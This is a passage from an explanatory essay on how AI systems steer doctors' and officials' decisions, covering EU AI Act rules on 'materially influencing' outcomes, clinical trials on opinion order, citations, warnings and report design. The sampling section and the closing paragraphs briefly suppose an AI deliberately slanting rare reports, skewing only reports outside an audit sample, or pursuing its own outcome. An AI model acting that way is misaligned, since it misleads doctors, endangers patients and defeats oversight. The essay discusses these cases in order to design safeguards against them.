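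The Court set no figure for "strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That finding resembles an acceptance rate and has the same weakness, because the debts that lowered someone's score might have led the bank to refuse anyway. A measure of influence would compare similar applicants with different scores. If banks approve 85% of applicants just above a cut-off and 20% of nearly identical applicants just below it, the score changes about 65 in 100 decisions near the cut-off.

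The EU's AI Act contains a similar test. It lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and the examination of visa applications. Article 6(3), quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026), exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must meet one of four conditions, such as performing "a narrow procedural task" or a task that prepares for an assessment.

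Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't escape the rules just by adding a human who makes the final decision. Software that scans visa documents and files them in fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it ranks, hides or labels documents as "useful" or "less useful". An AI that gives an official general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, may count as preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome in a specific case does not. Companies also can't escape the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess the parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

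These rules sensibly treat hiding a document as more than clerical work. By the same reasoning, a summary that leaves out facts about an applicant should not count as a narrow procedural task, although the guidelines don't state this. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which would include a credit-scoring system like SCHUFA's, or to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

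But the European Commission would judge influence by the type of task rather than measure it. Providers assess their own systems against the four conditions for exemption, and no separate test measures the remaining risk. A system that only prepares a file could qualify even if it could greatly change the human's decision, while one whose recommendations everyone ignores would not. Experiments could show which preparatory tasks deserve the exemption, and the Commission has the power to amend the conditions.

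There is time to run them before the rules for the listed uses apply. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and the final version would not be binding either, because only the Court of Justice can settle what "materially influencing" means.

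A legal limit on steering would also require larger trials than most that researchers have run with doctors. Suppose a regulator allowed a steering range of up to 0.20. The trial with 100 doctors per group, which found 0.24 with an interval from 0.11 to 0.37, couldn't show whether the system had broken the limit. If the estimate stayed at 0.24, ruling out 0.20 would take more than 1,100 doctors per group.

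## What reduces the influence, and at what cost?

A hospital that finds its AI steering doctors can keep using it but change when doctors see its opinion, what the report contains, or who checks the facts. Most of the evidence concerns suggested diagnoses, and less of it covers how to protect doctors from a one-sided choice of questions.

### Who gives an opinion first

If doctors write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the AI can't supply their first idea. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US doctors, who each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group consulted a customised version of GPT-4 on each case before answering. The other group answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its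 opinion.

| How the doctors worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only (the second group's first answers) | 75% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's opinion | 82% |
| AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI clearly beat ordinary resources. They differed from each other by three points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better (1.1% to 16%). In the other group, reading the AI's opinion improved this part of the answer in 52 cases and made it worse in 12.

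The AI was also less independent when it went second. It was told to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it seems to have copied them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's "independent" list 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. The researchers didn't make this comparison for the doctors, so the trial doesn't show which order better protects a doctor's own judgement.

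Some of the same researchers then tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*). When given a doctor's list of diagnoses that lacked the correct one, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Adding a sentence in which the doctor admitted to being unsure recovered most or all of the loss in the three models tested with it. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking the more compliant models for their opinion before telling them the doctor's. By the same logic, a hospital could keep the triage nurse's "heart failure" from a history-taking AI until the interview is over.

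Studies disagree about what happens when doctors record their own view before seeing the AI's advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own view first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer, but they found the AI less useful. In an experiment with physicians, *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* found that those who received advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

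Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern of agreement in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*. Five specialists who diagnosed a set of rare hormonal disorders before getting the AI's help ended up close to its answers (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88). Six other doctors, who had the AI's help from the start, matched it less closely (0.29 to 0.75) and were about as accurate as the first group. The groups were tiny and differed in experience. The AI was also far better than such specialists working alone (57% against 35%), so they had good reason to adopt its answers.

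Committing to a judgment first therefore doesn't guarantee independence, but it takes little extra time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added about a minute per case, a difference that could be due to chance. It may also reassure patients. Participants in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* were wary of diagnostic AI, but not when the doctor formed a view before looking at its output.

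All these doctors started with the facts in front of them. When an AI has taken the history, the doctor could read the transcript and write a differential diagnosis before seeing the AI's. That would remove the effect of the AI's suggestion but not the effect of its choice of questions. To limit that too, the doctor could first read only the patient's complaint and write a few questions the report must answer. A doctor who wrote "any time in bed?" would notice if the report didn't mention it. None of these experiments tried this.

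### Warnings and signs of confidence

The easiest safeguard to add is a general warning. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. They switched 15.9% of the time when the screen displayed the warning and 15.3% when it didn't. So few students followed the advice that there was little influence for a warning to reduce. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but it gives hospitals no reason to rely on a disclaimer.

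A warning can be more useful if it shows doctors which answers to doubt. For example, the screen could mark each answer green or red by the AI's confidence. These marks also steer the doctor, because they encourage accepting green answers and questioning red ones, so whoever sets the colours affects the decision. This helps if the colours track accuracy, but a doctor who trusts them may check a green answer less carefully than an unmarked one.

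Citations are a sign of reliability, but they can lead people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

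The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer.

| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept their own answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the impression of support wasn't randomly assigned. A physician who found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Even so, citations didn't protect these physicians well against wrong answers that appeared to have support.

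Uncertainty scores and explanations have similar limits. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of an AI that displayed its uncertainty. They agreed with the AI in 12 of the 30 responses where its prediction was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

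A confidence signal also gives no information about questions the AI didn't ask. A green mark beside "heart failure" could therefore make the doctor less likely to ask about bed rest.

### Changing what the report contains

Four changes to the report would each remove some of the AI's choices.

| Change | What it limits | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report symptoms, not diagnoses | Suggested diagnoses | Randomised trials of human labels, with mixed results | Doctors lose correct suggestions |
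| Attach the full transcript | Omissions, order and wording in the summary | The AMIE studies used one, but had no group without it | Reading time |
| List what the AI didn't ask | Silence mistaken for "no" | A proposal that the AMIE and PreA trials didn't test | More to read, and someone must choose the list |
| Ask a fixed set of questions | The AI's choice of questions | A proposal that the AMIE and PreA trials didn't test | The AI can't follow up on the unexpected |

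Leaving out the diagnosis would have kept the Swiss students from seeing a wrong one, but it would also have deprived the Dutch interns of a suggestion that seemed to help some of them recognise a twisted ovary. One compromise is to show the AI's diagnosis after the doctor has made their own. But a list of symptoms can also suggest a diagnosis. For instance, a list that opens with swollen ankles and sleeping on three pillows suggests heart failure.

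A doctor who has time can check the summary against a transcript. Clinicians in the CARE study spent 11 minutes per review and still found only about half of the known omissions. Programs that detect omissions can help, but they don't help when a question was never asked.

A list of unasked questions would fill that gap. In the earlier example of 100 breathless patients who had all spent days in bed, the AI asked 65 about bed rest and mentioned it in 55 summaries. If the report marked bed rest as "not asked" for the other 35 and the doctor followed up on half of those, the doctor would learn about it for about 72 patients instead of 55. But an interview omits hundreds of possible questions, so the list has to be short. If the AI writes the list, it may overlook bed rest there too. Doctors could instead write a list for each common complaint, starting with the items in the Wells score.

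If a fixed questionnaire included bed rest, the AI would ask all 100 patients about it. If its summaries dropped the answer at the same rate as before, the doctor would learn about 85 of them. But a fixed list could miss concerns like the two that came up only in AMIE's open-ended chats in Boston. A hospital could get some of the benefits of both approaches by requiring a core set of questions and letting the AI add its own.

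### A second source of facts

A second gatherer can ask about what the first one missed, provided the two don't miss the same things. Suppose each fails to ask about bed rest in 20% of interviews. If their failures are independent, both miss it in only 4%. If the second misses it in 80% of the interviews where the first does, both miss it in 16%, and the hospital has doubled the interviewing to reduce misses by only 4 percentage points.

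Similar AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Choosing another company's model may not be enough to avoid shared errors, since *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared, confident errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, though on only 46 questions.

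These studies tested answers to multiple-choice questions, and models that give the same wrong answers may not leave out the same questions in an interview. Gathering facts also has an advantage over voting on answers. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but voting couldn't show which one. If either of two gatherers reports that the patient spent four days in bed, the doctor has that fact without needing a majority.

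A different method of gathering information is probably a better safeguard than a second chatbot. A nurse could use a short fixed questionnaire, or a program could search old records for earlier clots. The theory of competing gatherers suggests that giving two AIs opposed aims can also help, for example by having one look for evidence of heart failure and the other for evidence of a clot.

Doctors could also question a random sample of patients before reading the AI's report. Suppose the AI misses an important fact for 50 of 1,000 patients, and doctors thoroughly question a random 100 of the 1,000. They would find about five of the 50 failures. The other 45 or so patients would get no direct benefit, but the hospital would learn roughly how often the AI fails and could correct the AI for everyone.

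Sampling is much weaker against rare, deliberate slanting. If the AI slants one report in 200, a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none of the slanted reports. Doctors would have to question about 600 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The AI must also not know which patients are in the sample, or it could slant only the other patients' reports.

### Helping doctors reason

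Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) report in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* that courses teaching doctors to recognise their own biases have raised awareness without reducing errors. Instructions that doctors follow while diagnosing have worked better. One is deliberate reflection, in which a doctor lists the findings for and against a first diagnosis, and any findings the patient would be expected to have with that diagnosis but doesn't. The doctor then does the same for each alternative.

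Mamede and colleagues used this procedure to train 91 junior doctors in Brazil. Half practised on diseases that cause long-term diarrhoea and half on diseases that cause jaundice, and all then compared their lists with experts' lists. A week later, the researchers showed them a case of one disease, followed by similar-looking cases of other diseases. Doctors who had practised on the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on the similar-looking cases, compared with 0.24 for the other doctors. On cases where nothing had misled them, practice made no clear difference.

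The training took two hours and covered one group of diseases, so a hospital would have to repeat it for breathlessness, chest pain and so on. It also targeted availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, so it may work less well against an AI's explicit suggestion.

Considering the opposite means asking what would be true if one's first idea were wrong. Deliberate reflection includes this, because the doctor must list evidence against the favoured diagnosis, but the Brazilian trial can't show how much that step contributed. Considering the opposite could also help doctors notice missing facts. A doctor who lists what they would expect if the patient had a clot might think of bed rest and notice that the report doesn't mention it. The trial didn't test this, because its written cases contained every fact the doctors needed.

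Time pressure may undermine any safeguard that adds work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that AI advice influenced experts' judgements more when the experts were short of time.

### When less influence means worse decisions

Most of these safeguards can make doctors reject good advice as well as bad. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone, and that the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently. When the two disagree, the doctor adopts correct advice with probability *a* and resists incorrect advice with probability *r*. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor's accuracy with the AI is

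(0.75 × 0.90) + (0.25 × 0.90 × *a*) + (0.75 × 0.10 × *r*).

The first term covers cases where the AI and the doctor are both right, the second covers cases where only the AI is right, and the third covers cases where only the doctor is right. The rates that Chanda and colleagues measured can represent a sceptical doctor (*a* = 0.34, *r* = 0.92) and a trusting one (*a* = 0.77, *r* = 0.35).

| Who decides | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
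|---|---|---|
| Doctor without the AI | 75% | 75% |
| Sceptical doctor with the AI | 82% | 79% |
| Trusting doctor with the AI | 87% | 74% |
| AI alone | 90% | 70% |

A safeguard that turned trusting doctors into sceptical ones would cause about five more wrong decisions per 100 with the better AI and prevent about five per 100 with the weaker one. The calculation counts all errors equally. Real doctors and AIs often find the same cases difficult, which would change the figures.

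The trials suggest that ignoring good advice is a problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing answers from an AI they had been told was right about 76% of the time. The more confident they were beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting recommendation. As AI improves, doctors will be wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with it, so scepticism will do more harm.

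Checking also takes time. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the chatbot PreA shortened consultations by about 76 seconds, so a doctor who spent a minute repeating its questions would lose most of the saving. Repeating the whole history would remove all of it. Repeating questions with only one patient in ten would preserve most of the saving but leave the other nine unchecked.

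### Accepting the influence and governing its quality

One response is to make sure that the AI's influence improves decisions, rather than try to minimise it. Anyone who gathers information influences the person who decides, and the alternative to an AI is often a tired junior doctor whose omissions nobody counts. An AI's interviews are easier to study because a hospital can keep them all. If the hospital finds that the AI rarely asks about bed rest, it can change the instructions once and improve thousands of interviews. Retraining hundreds of nurses and doctors would take much longer.

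Governing quality would mean setting standards for the AI's work and checking that it meets them. The hospital could require certain questions for each complaint, test the AI on simulated patients before every update, and compare its performance in those tests with its daily interviews. It could follow up with patients sent home to look for missed illnesses. It should also avoid rewarding the AI when doctors accept its reports.

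The main objection is that good average results don't rule out rare but serious steering. An AI could improve 99 decisions in 100 and slant the other, and its record would still look excellent. Doctors who rely on it might also lose the skill to notice the slanted one. Designs that give the AI no motive to steer, such as some oracle proposals, address part of this problem. But a hospital buying a commercial system may not be able to verify its motives.

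How much speed or accuracy a hospital should give up for independence from the AI therefore depends on why the AI might be wrong. If its errors are accidental, the hospital can measure them and accept strong influence wherever the AI outperforms its doctors. If the AI might be pursuing an outcome of its own, its past accuracy is weaker evidence about the next case, and it is reasonable to lose some speed or accuracy to get facts that the AI did not select. The hospital can limit that loss by reserving independent questioning for decisions where a mistake would be hard to reverse, such as sending home a breathless patient who might have a clot.
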